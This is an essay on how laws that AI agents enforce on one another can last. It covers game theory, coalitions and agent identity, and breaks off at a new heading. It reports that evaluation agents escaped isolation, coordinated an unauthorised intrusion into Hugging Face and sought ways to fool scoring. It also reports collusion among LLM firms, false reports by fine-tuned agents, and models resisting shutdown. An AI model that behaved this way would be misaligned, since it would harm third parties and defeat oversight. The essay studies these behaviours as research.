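# How laws that AI agents enforce on one another can be made to last

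## What it means for AI agents to keep laws they dislike

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. In most current agents, called LLM agents, a large language model (LLM) makes the choices, usually with the help of tools and a memory. Agents that share an environment compete for whatever is scarce, such as computing time or customers, and can interfere with one another. Human societies handle these problems through laws, courts and police. Computer scientists have worked on software counterparts since about 1990, and the work has become practical in 2026, now that companies and individuals run thousands of agents in shared environments. People cannot watch that many agents, so other agents have to do much of the enforcing.

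Agents that serve different parties will seldom want the same laws. Whether the laws can last despite this is partly a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly one for research on how human institutions survive.

### A shared pool and its laws

A law in a population of agents is a public rule with a stated consequence for breaking it. An institution consists of the laws together with the procedures and agents that judge, enforce and change them. An enforcer is an agent that monitors, judges or punishes other agents under the laws.

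In a hypothetical example, three groups of agents, A, B and C, share a pool of computing power that supplies 100 units a day. A group is a set of agents whose goals are close enough for them to act as one party; all the agents that one company runs might form a group. The laws give 40 units to A, 35 to B and 25 to C, and forbid any group to take more. A group caught taking more loses 20 units from its later shares. Each group supplies some of the enforcers, who read the meters, decide whether a group has broken the laws and apply the penalty.

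The numbers are invented, but similar arrangements exist. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, where about ten thousand research agents draw on a single pool of compute credit. A few hundred lead agents write proposals, a fixed panel of three AI judges scores them, and a human "mayor" sets the size of the pool and decides what to invite proposals for. These judges are separate from the laboratories that compete for credit, whereas A, B and C have to police one another.

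A designer can protect the shares by regimentation or by enforcement. Regimentation means building the environment so that a forbidden action cannot be carried out. For example, the scheduler rejects any job that would put A over 40 units. Enforcement means letting the job run, detecting the violation afterwards and penalising A. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between them as a decision about a system's architecture. Regimentation seems better where it is possible, but often it isn't. A scheduler can compare a number with a quota, but a law against deceptive advertising requires judgement about each advertisement.

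Agents can also get around regimentation. In July 2026, OpenAI meant some 1,200 agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations to work in isolation, but Asaria and colleagues report that the agents found a covert channel in a shared package cache and used it as a message board. According to Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A penalty can still deter an agent that has found a way past a technical barrier, provided that someone notices the violation and acts.

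### Keeping a law without liking it

Here, A "dislikes" the laws if it would choose other laws if it could, whether or not it has feelings about them. A might want shares in proportion to the number of agents, which would give it 60 units. B might want shares based on results, and C might want equal thirds. Since the pool is fixed, no division can be everyone's favourite.

A cannot pick the laws by itself, so it decides whether to keep them by comparing what it gets from keeping them with what it gets from breaking them, given what the others do. Suppose that C keeps to its share throughout. A group that takes more than its share gains 6 units of useful computing, but its extra jobs interrupt the work of the other groups, each of which loses 8 units. Enforcers catch half of all violations and the penalty is 20 units, so a violator can expect to lose 10.

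| A | B | Without enforcement: A gets, B gets | With enforcement: A gets, B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the law | keeps the law | 40, 35 | 40, 35 |
| takes more | keeps the law | 46, 27 | 36, 27 |
| keeps the law | takes more | 32, 41 | 32, 31 |
| takes more | takes more | 38, 33 | 28, 23 |

Without enforcement, A does better by taking more whatever B does. It gets 46 rather than 40 if B keeps the law, and 38 rather than 32 if B breaks it. The same is true of B, so both take more and end with 38 and 33, although they could have had 40 and 35 if both had kept the law. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same. With enforcement, A gets 40 by keeping the law and 36 by breaking it if B complies, and 32 rather than 28 if B does not. B also does better by complying in either case, so the only equilibrium is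 for both to comply. A would still rather have 60 units, but it keeps the law because 40 is more than 36.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that the chance of evidence triggering a penalty, multiplied by the resulting loss, must be at least as large as the gain from misbehaving. In the example, the expected loss is 10 and the gain is 6, which meets the condition. Agents can meet it even if they care only about profit and would collude if nobody stopped them.

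The same team tested the idea in a simulated market in which two LLM firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Without intervention, the firms tended to divide the market between them, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Prohibiting collusion in the firms' prompts did not reliably reduce it. When a program outside the market looked for signs of collusion, issued warnings and imposed fines and suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. The team ran each of the three arrangements 90 times, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the governed firms also received regular notices about their standing and credits for good conduct. The models, among them GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the frontier. The enforcer was also software with no stake in the market, so the experiment does not show how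 agents with a stake would have enforced the rules.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical companion to the market experiment, argues against relying on training agents to obey the law for its own sake. It argues that training can leave a model with goals its developers did not intend, and that agents that each behave well alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. It proposes keeping the training and adding an environment in which agents benefit from complying. That seems prudent, though it shifts the burden to whoever maintains the environment.

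The table is based on the assumption that some agent will take on that burden. The agent has to read the meters and apply the penalty, which takes time and may provoke the punished group. Laws are self-enforcing when agents keep and enforce them because doing so is each agent's best choice given what the others do. The table does not guarantee that the laws meet this condition.

### Breaking laws, failing to enforce them, replacing them

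If agent A runs an extra job overnight, it breaks a law. The laws can last despite many such violations. In the example, agents still do better by complying even though enforcers miss half of all violations.

It is more serious if the meters show A's extra job but no enforcer acts. B's enforcers and C's may each wait for the other to act. An agent that obeys the law but leaves the work of punishing violators to others is a second-order free-rider. If every enforcer becomes one, the figures in the right-hand column of the table return to those in the left.

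Enforcers can also act for the wrong reasons. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let LLM agents report one another for breaking shared rules, and any report removed its target from the simulation. Half of the agents were "bad", which in one version meant that the researchers had fine-tuned them on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. In a simulated social media market and a contest between chatbots, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In a simulated fishery, they reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An advertiser gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, while in a fishery the neighbours who overfish do the damage.

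Now suppose that A and B agree to discard the laws and divide the pool between themselves, 55 units to A and 45 to B. Two or more groups that act together like this form a coalition. Heavier fines would not help C, because once the laws are gone A and B have broken none, and they can appoint their own enforcers. Nash equilibrium does not rule this out either, because it requires only that no party would gain by moving alone, and A and B move together. Whether they succeed depends on their power, meaning the compute, money, access or skill they could contribute to overturning or defending the laws. Laws are stable when no group or coalition able to overturn them would gain by doing so, even if each group would prefer different laws.

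An institution can also let its members change its laws by an agreed procedure without failing. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports on LLM agents in a shared fishery who wrote laws as short computer programs, voted on them and lived under those that passed. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing some members, but almost never enacted them. Since they kept laws they knew how to improve, a law's survival is weak evidence that anyone is content with it.

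### Social laws before language models

The earliest work left this out because it assumed that agents would obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had mobile robots in mind. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred of them, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter between the robots, and robots that stopped to negotiate at each one would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed fixing a few rules in advance. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

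They also showed how much the choice of law matters. On a square grid with *n* points to a side, one safe law sends all the robots along a single winding circuit through every point. No robots collide, but a robot may have to take about *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring point. A more efficient law divides the grid into one-way lanes with priority at the junctions. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid and can sense their immediate neighbours, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes little more than *t* + 2*n*. Stricter laws make the other robots more predictable but leave each robot fewer moves, so the designer has to balance the two. In the general model, a social law lists actions and the conditions under which each is forbidden. A law is useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully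 do. Finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

At the end of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz named "law-abiding citizenship" as one of the harder assumptions to relax, and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) took up part of this question in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. He observed that if every agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a given law. He studied encounters between two agents that each judge a strategy by its worst outcome. He calls a law stable if neither agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff by using a forbidden strategy while the other obeys, and if all the permitted strategies guarantee an agent the same payoff. Laws that permit several actions are stable in some encounters where no law prescribing a single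 pair of actions is. In other encounters no stable law exists. His definition only guards against an agent that deviates alone, so it would not protect C from A and B together.

Other researchers represented laws more explicitly in the software. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *The Evolution of Artificial Social Systems*, built on the idea that a social law should reduce the need for both central control and settling conflicts on the spot. The field of normative multi-agent systems had its own symposium the same year, with proceedings published as AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). A normative system represents obligations and prohibitions as objects that programs can inspect and reason about, so an agent can know a rule and still break it.

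Electronic institutions were the engineering side of this work. A designer specified the roles, permitted messages and rules in machine-readable form, and a layer of software admitted agents and applied sanctions. One such layer, AMELI, enforced the specification regardless of the agents' internal workings, according to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026). That suited open systems, in which an operator cannot inspect every newcomer's code. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note in their history of the field that detecting violations remained the bottleneck. Deciding to punish them was easier, because software like AMELI needed no incentive, such as a share of a pool to protect.

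### The question returns with LLM agents

Asaria and colleagues complain that builders of LLM systems have largely ignored these tools. Evidence from the largest open populations of agents supports this. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) studied OpenClaw, a family of agents that individuals run independently across the internet, and Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of them active when researchers counted. Ruan listed 64 institutional functions based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory and found public evidence for at most 19 per cent of them, with a range of 17 to 30 per cent under other assumptions. A yes-or-no list derived from a theory of human society is a crude measure, but even at the top of that range, most of the functions lack public evidence.

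Törnberg makes the fullest case for treating institutional design as a subject of AI research. He argues that the same population can produce very different results under different rules, so research on individual models cannot settle how a population will behave. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports the premise with simulated markets in which changing only the rules altered prices, efficiency and the division of gains among LLM agents. In the July incident, agents developed conventions and a division of labour that nobody had planned. Asaria and colleagues conclude from it that a large population will organise itself whether or not anyone designs its organisation. One incident is weak evidence for so general a claim, but it does show that institutions can form even when nobody designs them.

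Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions. Three of them are that those who benefit from a common good should contribute to it, that agents should be able to contest authoritative decisions, and that people should keep control over collective purposes. He presents the principles as propositions to test by running matched populations under different rules. He illustrates them mainly with scientific publishing, where he runs a journal for AI agents.

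There are two doubts about the programme. The first is that more capable agents might solve their collective problems by reasoning, without institutions. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) tries to find where each works better. The second is that there may be little to study yet. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a true agent society needs four things: agents with their own objectives, rules with consequences, real autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. They think no existing system has all four. An agent with its own objective can comply with its platform's aims, ignore them or undermine them, but many existing simulations give their agents shared goals.

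Törnberg's argument about identity bears most directly on A, B and C. Human sanctions work on people who will still be around later and have a reputation to lose. Operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under another name, which weakens both reputation and punishment. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations to account, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. The penalty in the example comes out of A's share of the pool because, if the enforcers only shut down the agent that ran A's extra job, A could start another copy and carry on.

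## Working out which groups could overturn the laws

Whether laws are stable depends on who can overturn them. A designer therefore has to start by listing the groups, estimating the power of each, and calculating which coalitions would have enough to overturn them.

Suppose that groups A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units of computing, that each group's power equals its computing, and that overturning the laws takes more than 50 units. No group can do it alone, but any two can, since A and B together have 75 units, A and C have 65, and B and C have 60. C has the least power, but it belongs to as many successful pairs as A does.

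With *n* groups there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, counting single groups, which is 7 for three groups and more than a million for twenty. The designer can skip most of them, because a coalition strong enough to overturn the laws stays strong enough when others join. The designer only needs to list the coalitions that could overturn the laws but couldn't if any group left, which here are the three pairs. Whether a pair would want to act depends on what it would gain, which is a separate calculation.

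The threshold matters as much as each group's power. If overturning the laws took more than 62 units, B and C could no longer do it together, and above 75 no pair could. The designer will not know any of these numbers exactly. Computing is easy to meter, but access and skill are not, and they don't simply add up. An agent that can rewrite the scheduler's settings may have more power than one with ten extra units of computing. It seems safer to estimate each group's power as a range and to assume that any coalition that might cross the threshold can overturn the laws.

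### When two groups are really one

Now suppose that B and C are copies of the same agent with the same goals, which two companies run under different names. They are then one group with 60 units, which can overturn the laws alone. The meters would show no change. Because they share goals, B and C could skip most of the steps that a designer who had listed three groups would expect them to need: finding each other, agreeing on how to divide the pool and trusting each other to keep the agreement.

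The opposite mistake is also possible. A's agents might pursue two different sets of goals, with 20 units behind each.

| How the agents really divide | Power | Smallest coalitions that can overturn the laws |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are separate | 40, 35, 25 | any two |
| B and C share their goals | 40, 60 | B and C, as one group |
| A is two groups | 20, 20, 35, 25 | B with any other group, or the other three without B |

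If A is two groups, C and one half of A have only 45 units together, so they need a third party. Everyone now wants B as a partner, though B's own power hasn't changed.

Agents can also act together without sharing goals. Törnberg warns that agents that look independent may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. If B and C shared a model, a single misleading message might persuade both that the laws no longer applied. The designer would then face 60 units of power acting at once, even though B and C had never agreed to act together.

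### What counts as one agent

Whether B and C are copies of one agent depends on what counts as one agent. Filan suggests three possibilities in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Salib, a law professor. An agent might be a copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It might be the weights plus the software that gives the model tools, or all of that plus the context, in which case every new conversation would start a new agent.

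The definition of an agent greatly affects the count. When B runs 500 instances, or running copies, of one model, it has one agent if agents are weights and 500 if they are instances. If an agent is an instance together with its memory, it can survive a restart that preserves the memory, but two instances with different memories are different agents. If C runs the same model as B, counting by weights makes all their instances one agent.

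Philosophers have found problems with each option. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that one model can behave so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. An instance on a particular machine may be no more consistent. A conversation seems a better unit, but some systems switch models partway through, so a single conversation would contain several minds. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six candidates, including a model's whole lineage and the character it plays.

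Salib doubts that there is a natural unit. He would draw the boundary wherever it made legal rights cheapest to administer, taking account of how similar the agents' preferences are and how well they can communicate. He notes that the law once gave property rights to households rather than to each member, which worked tolerably because family members mostly want one another to do well. Treating members of two feuding clans as a single legal person would work less well.

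To list the groups that could overturn the laws, a designer needs to know whether the agents of B and C would work for the same result. Even if they are copies of each other, they may not. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that many goals are "indexical", meaning that they refer to the agent that has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, two identical agents that each want to serve their own customer become rivals when the customers compete for computing power.

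Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, as a sign that some models care about their copies. Models that resisted being shut down resisted more when their instructions said that the machine held the only copy of them. But the same instructions also said that the model would never run again, which might have made even a model that cared nothing for copies resist more.

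Hao and Ho (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs about what the word "I" refers to, after removing from the pairs any statement of what the model wanted or ought to do.

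After this training, models that had learned to identify with their weights recognised the identical deployment as themselves in 70 per cent of answers. Models that identified with their goal did so in 80 per cent, and those that identified with a single running process did so in none. Hao and Ho also proposed shutting each model down and giving its work to a substitute. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time if the substitute was identical and 58 per cent if it was unrelated. Those that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time for an identical substitute and only 18 per cent for an unrelated one.

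If the same holds for working agents, B and C could become one group without anyone intending it and without either changing its weights very much. A copy that regards another copy as itself has little reason to object when computing power moves between them. But the models in the experiment chose from labelled options in written scenarios. Hao and Ho did not test whether a model would help an identical deployment break rules if that made it do worse at its own task.

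### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two jobs a system for identifying agents might do. Thin identification ties each act of an AI to a human principal, the person or company it acts for, much as banks check who their customers are. Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

They illustrate the second job with twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. But suppose both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to what Betty did and hand her own money to Betty before a court can take it, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

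Thin identification would reveal whether a single company was running two of the groups A, B and C under different names. That is well worth knowing, and it is easier to detect than two unconnected companies buying agents with the same goals. Thin identification would miss the second case, and it might even reassure the designer, since the records would show two owners.

Thick identification would show which groups could overturn the laws, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. An agent can start seventeen copies of itself for a twenty-minute job and then delete them. Agents built on different companies' models can work as a team. An operator can replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Observers mostly have to infer goals from behaviour, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

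Arbel and colleagues propose letting the units form on their own through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. An A-corp could hold money and computing power in its own name and would act only through a digital certificate. The AIs that controlled one would have reason to share its certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might spend the company's resources on something else. A-corps that shared their certificates carelessly would tend to run out of resources and close. Those that survived should each behave like a single agent with steady goals.

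This would give a designer something definite to list, along with a record of what each unit owns. But it is only a proposal, and the sorting would take time. It also addresses only half of the problem, because the incentives encourage unity inside each A-corp but don't prevent two A-corps from having the same goals. B and C could both be well-run A-corps and still be one group with 60 units.

### The agents that organised themselves in July 2026

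The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the best-documented case of a group that nobody had listed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs.

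OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own cybersecurity task, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. The board began when one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help where others could see it. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon took part in the attack.

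The agents took on distinct roles. The founder passed its work to a successor, which became a coordinator. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the successor had a larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would inform the other agents. Other agents acted as owners of shared resources, so they could tell everyone else to hold off. An agent with a risky plan was supposed to announce it and allow time for a veto.

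The agents seem to have shared an interest because they faced the same obstacle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. An agent with such a task could gain from any general way to fool the scoring system, whoever found it. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and some agents took risks that could not benefit themselves.

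To predict this group, the designer would have needed to ask which agents faced the same obstacle and had some way to talk about it. The more obvious ways of listing groups would not have predicted it. A list by owner would have had one entry, OpenAI, which did not want the attack. A list by model would have failed because agents running on at least two models took part, and some agents that found the board refused to join or tried to stop particular actions. A list by task would have had hundreds of entries.

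The case supports only limited conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any important omissions. The agents they studied were running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. Because those agents mostly wanted the same thing, the case is better evidence of how a group forms than of whether rivals like A and B could form a coalition.

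### How easily rivals might combine

A and B want different things, so a coalition between them depends on trust. If they overturn the laws on the understanding that A gets 55 units and B gets 45, B has to worry that A will take everything once the laws are gone. Human conspirators have the same worry, and it probably prevents many conspiracies. People have long disagreed about whether it would deter AIs.

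Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would be catastrophic, think distrust might not keep AIs from acting together. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect advanced AIs to have ways of coordinating that humans lack. A and B might inspect each other's minds to check that neither was planning a betrayal. If their minds were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be readable. They might also supervise the construction of a third AI, built to divide the pool 55 to 45, and give it everything they have. Or they might merge directly. The designer would then face one agent with 75 units and no internal distrust. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether a single AI will emerge is "a hard call". By "a single AI" they mean any amount of machinery that does not seriously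 compete with itself, which is close to what this account calls a group.

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, expects a slower change. He argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees, differs between AIs and does not rise automatically with intelligence. He thinks some AIs will eventually coordinate far better than people do, but that people will hand over control of the world before then, when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating. If agents combine gradually, people should be able to see power concentrating and respond before the harm becomes extreme. He also thinks a legal system can survive when some members coordinate better with one another than with everyone else, as human legal systems do.

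Barnett's claim is mainly about timing, and it can hold even if a gradual path ends in a merger. If he is right, the designer has to deal with coalitions that form slowly and sometimes fall apart, at least for as long as people are in charge. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any list of separate groups could become obsolete as soon as the agents on it learned to verify one another.

The July incident gives each side some support. The agents were far from merging. They sent text messages, overwrote one another's work and argued about it. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. For most of the period they could not be sure who had written a message. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign messages cryptographically, but only 19 had posted keys by 13 July, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. This looks more like a large,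 hurried human organisation than a single mind, as Barnett would expect of current systems.

The episode is less encouraging for his view that people would notice in time. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was, and OpenAI uncovered the activity behind the attack only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it was not running on these evaluations. The warning signs were visible, so the failure was partly one of attention, which better monitoring could correct.

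A designer cannot wait for the dispute to end, but can repeat the calculation assuming that some of the groups have combined. If any two of A, B and C combined, they would have a majority and could overturn the laws. Smaller groups leave more room for error. If ten groups had 10 units each, it would take six of them to pass 50. If two of the ten turned out to be copies with the same goals, they would have 20 units and would still need to win over four others.

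## Choosing laws that no coalition gains by overturning

Two groups that could overturn the laws may choose not to if the laws already give both groups enough. The designer therefore has to look for laws that give enough to every coalition able to overturn them.

Let the total value of the pool be 1, so the laws give A 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. Suppose that any two groups can seize everything. A takeover destroys a share c of the total, because some customers leave for good and jobs stop while the groups fight over the scheduler. The winners divide the remaining 1 − c, and the third group gets nothing.

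### What every pair must get

If c is 0.1, B and C could seize 0.90. They get only 0.60 under the laws, so both would gain from a takeover that gave 0.50 to B and 0.40 to C. They would have no reason to take over if the laws gave them at least 0.90 between them. Game theorists say a division is in the core if every coalition gets at least what it could take for itself. The core can contain many divisions, one, or none.

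In the example, the core imposes one condition for each pair:

- A's share + B's share ≥ 1 − c
- A's share + C's share ≥ 1 − c
- B's share + C's share ≥ 1 − c

Adding the three conditions counts each group's share twice, and the shares sum to 1, so 2 ≥ 3(1 − c), or c ≥ 1/3. If a takeover would destroy less than a third of the value, no division satisfies all three pairs. If it would destroy a third or more, equal shares satisfy them all, because each pair already has 2/3 and could seize at most that much. No group can act alone, and all three acting together would only lose c, so neither case adds a condition. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved in the 1960s that a weighted version of this sum determines whether the core is empty for any number of groups, provided that they can divide the value freely.

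A quicker way to check a set of laws is to compare each group's share with c. A and B have everything that C does not, so their condition holds exactly when C's share is no more than c. The same is true of the other pairs, so the laws are stable exactly when no group's share is more than c. The present laws give A 0.40, so they are stable only if c is at least 0.40. If c were 0.35, B and C could seize 0.65 in place of their 0.60. The designer could prevent this by moving 0.05 from A to C. A's greater power does not entitle it to a larger share, because any two groups can win together.

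A higher c makes stable laws easier to find, but it also makes more unequal laws stable:

| Cost of overturning, c | Most that stable laws can give a group | Least that stable laws can give a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At c = 0.50, laws that split the pool equally between A and B are stable. C would help A overturn them, but A would gain nothing, because it already has half the pool and only half would remain afterward. C has some power to offer, but a party with none could not count on a share at any value of c.

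The loss from a takeover, c, is a share of everything the groups expect from the pool, which may run for a long time. If the pool will run for 300 days and a takeover would stop it for 30, c is only 0.1. A stoppage would have to last 100 days for c to reach 1/3. A designer could raise c by having the institution supply things that are slow to rebuild, such as identity records or a payment system, but this would also increase the damage from an accident or a failed takeover.

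The groups act on their own estimates of c. Suppose c is 0.40 but B and C believe it is 0.20. They will expect to seize 0.80, so they will attack laws that gave them 0.60. After damaging the pool, they will have the same 0.60 to divide. It seems prudent to keep the largest share below the lowest estimate of c that any group is likely to hold, if that estimate is above a third.

With more groups, the required c depends on how many of them a takeover needs. If there are ten groups of equal power and any six can win, equal shares give each set of six 0.60, so c has to be at least 0.40. No other division allows a lower c, because sets of six would still get 0.60 on average. So although small groups make a hidden alliance less dangerous, they need a higher c than three groups do. If a takeover needed nine of the ten groups, c would only have to be 0.1. The designer might arrange this by requiring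 nine separate keys to change the scheduler.

Raising the threshold can also favour one group. If B and C's 60 units of power were no longer enough, every successful coalition would need A. The conditions would still cap the shares of B and C at c but would not limit A's share. At c = 0, the only stable laws would give A the whole pool.

### When overturning costs nothing

If any two groups can win and c is 0, every division gives some pair a reason to act. A and B might start by taking everything:

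| Who acts | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

Both members of each new pair gain by acting, and after three changes the groups are back where they began.

Political scientists found a similar problem in majority voting, but it does not arise if the voters are choosing a single number. Suppose that A wants a penalty of 10 units, B wants 20 and C wants 30, and that each prefers penalties closer to its own favourite. If the penalty is 20, B and C will vote against lowering it, and A and B will vote against raising it, so no majority will overturn it.

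Now suppose the laws also set the maximum length of a job. Charles Plott (1967), in *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule*, showed that a stable policy rarely exists when voters care about two or more such features. For a policy to be stable, it typically has to be one voter's favorite, and the other voters have to form pairs whose members want to change it in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one voter's wishes can destroy this balance.

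Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976) examines what happens when every possible law can be overturned by some majority. If voters judge policies by their distance from a favourite, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. Whoever sets the order of the votes could therefore have great influence. Fiorina and Shepsle's *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980) describes majority rule as almost always out of equilibrium unless something restricts what voters want.

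These results matter even when seizing the scheduler by force would cause large losses. If the laws let any two groups change the shares by a vote, A and B can take the whole pool without interrupting any jobs, so c is close to 0 for that kind of change.

Plott and McKelvey showed which changes a majority would favour if it compared only the present policy with the next, but not that voters would keep making such changes. Groups may not make a change they favour because they foresee what would follow, distrust their partners, or face a procedure that blocks them.

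### Looking beyond the next change

How stable the laws are depends partly on how far ahead the groups look. B gained 0.10 by leaving A for C, then lost everything when C left it for A. If B had looked one change further ahead, it might have stayed with A. A different split with C would not have removed the danger, because A would still have had nothing and could always have offered one of them a better deal. Laws that give C nothing might therefore last even at c = 0, as long as B fears that C would drop it. But if B looked further still, it would see A coming back to it in the following round.

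Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) developed a general theory of this kind of foresight in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, each possible constitution determines what every party gets and which coalitions have the power to replace it, so changing the constitution may give someone else the power to make the next change. The parties care a great deal about the future and can predict what will follow, but they cannot commit in advance to how they will use their later power.

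Their simplest example has two parties, a country's rulers and its middle class. The payoffs below are invented but follow the example's order of preference.

| Constitution | Who can replace it | Rulers get each year | Middle class gets each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Rulers | 5 | 2 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 7 | 6 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 2 | 8 |

Both parties prefer constitutional monarchy to absolutism, and under absolutism the rulers could introduce it whenever they liked. They don't, because the middle class would use its new power to move on to democracy, where it would get 8 instead of 6. Democracy would then last, because the middle class controls it and has nothing better to move to. The rulers therefore have to choose between keeping absolutism and getting democracy after a short delay.

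If the delay is one year, the rulers gain 2 in that year and lose 3 in every year after it. They will refuse the reform if they value next year's payoff at more than 40 per cent of this year's. Absolutism lasts, although both parties would be better off under constitutional monarchy. The middle class can't solve the problem by promising to stop there, because nothing would hold it to the promise once it had the power to break it.

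Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin prove that a constitution is stable if no coalition with the power to replace it prefers another stable constitution. To avoid defining stability circularly, they order the constitutions so that each comes after any that a coalition able to replace it would prefer. In the example, the order is democracy, constitutional monarchy, absolutism. The first constitution must be stable, and they check each later one only against the stable ones they have already found.

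The ordering is impossible if preferences form a cycle, as they do when three groups divide a pool at c = 0. Acemoglu and his co-authors assume there are no such cycles. Their method therefore works better for choosing among a few sets of laws that put different parties in control than for dividing resources freely.

The same trap could easily appear among AI agents. Suppose A runs the scheduler alone. If it let B audit the meters, more customers would trust the pool and both groups would gain. But if an auditor could also block A's changes, B could use that power to demand joint control, leaving A worse off than it is now. A would therefore refuse the audit, and bad laws would survive because the better ones would not last. A designer who wanted the audit could let B read the meters but not change anything, so that the audit would no longer lead to joint control.

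Foresight can protect voting rules in a similar way. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) calls a voting rule self-maintaining if no coalition able to pass a decision under it would prefer a different rule. More rules maintain themselves when voters consider what a replacement would lead to, rather than only the replacement itself, because some voters reject a rule they like better than the present one for fear of what would come next. The paper shows this for voters whose preferences are independent of one another and not biased towards either option.

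Other theories of foresight concern whether any coalition could start a chain of changes that ends in something all its members prefer. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) traces this approach to work by Michael Chwe in 1994, and notes that the approach includes no probabilities, no discounting of the future and no account of the path the changes take. A designer can use it to identify laws that would last once in force, but not to predict whether a population would ever reach them. This is less of a problem if the designer can write the first laws, but it becomes one if a crisis overturns them and the agents have to reach new ones on their own.

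### Plots that would end in betrayal

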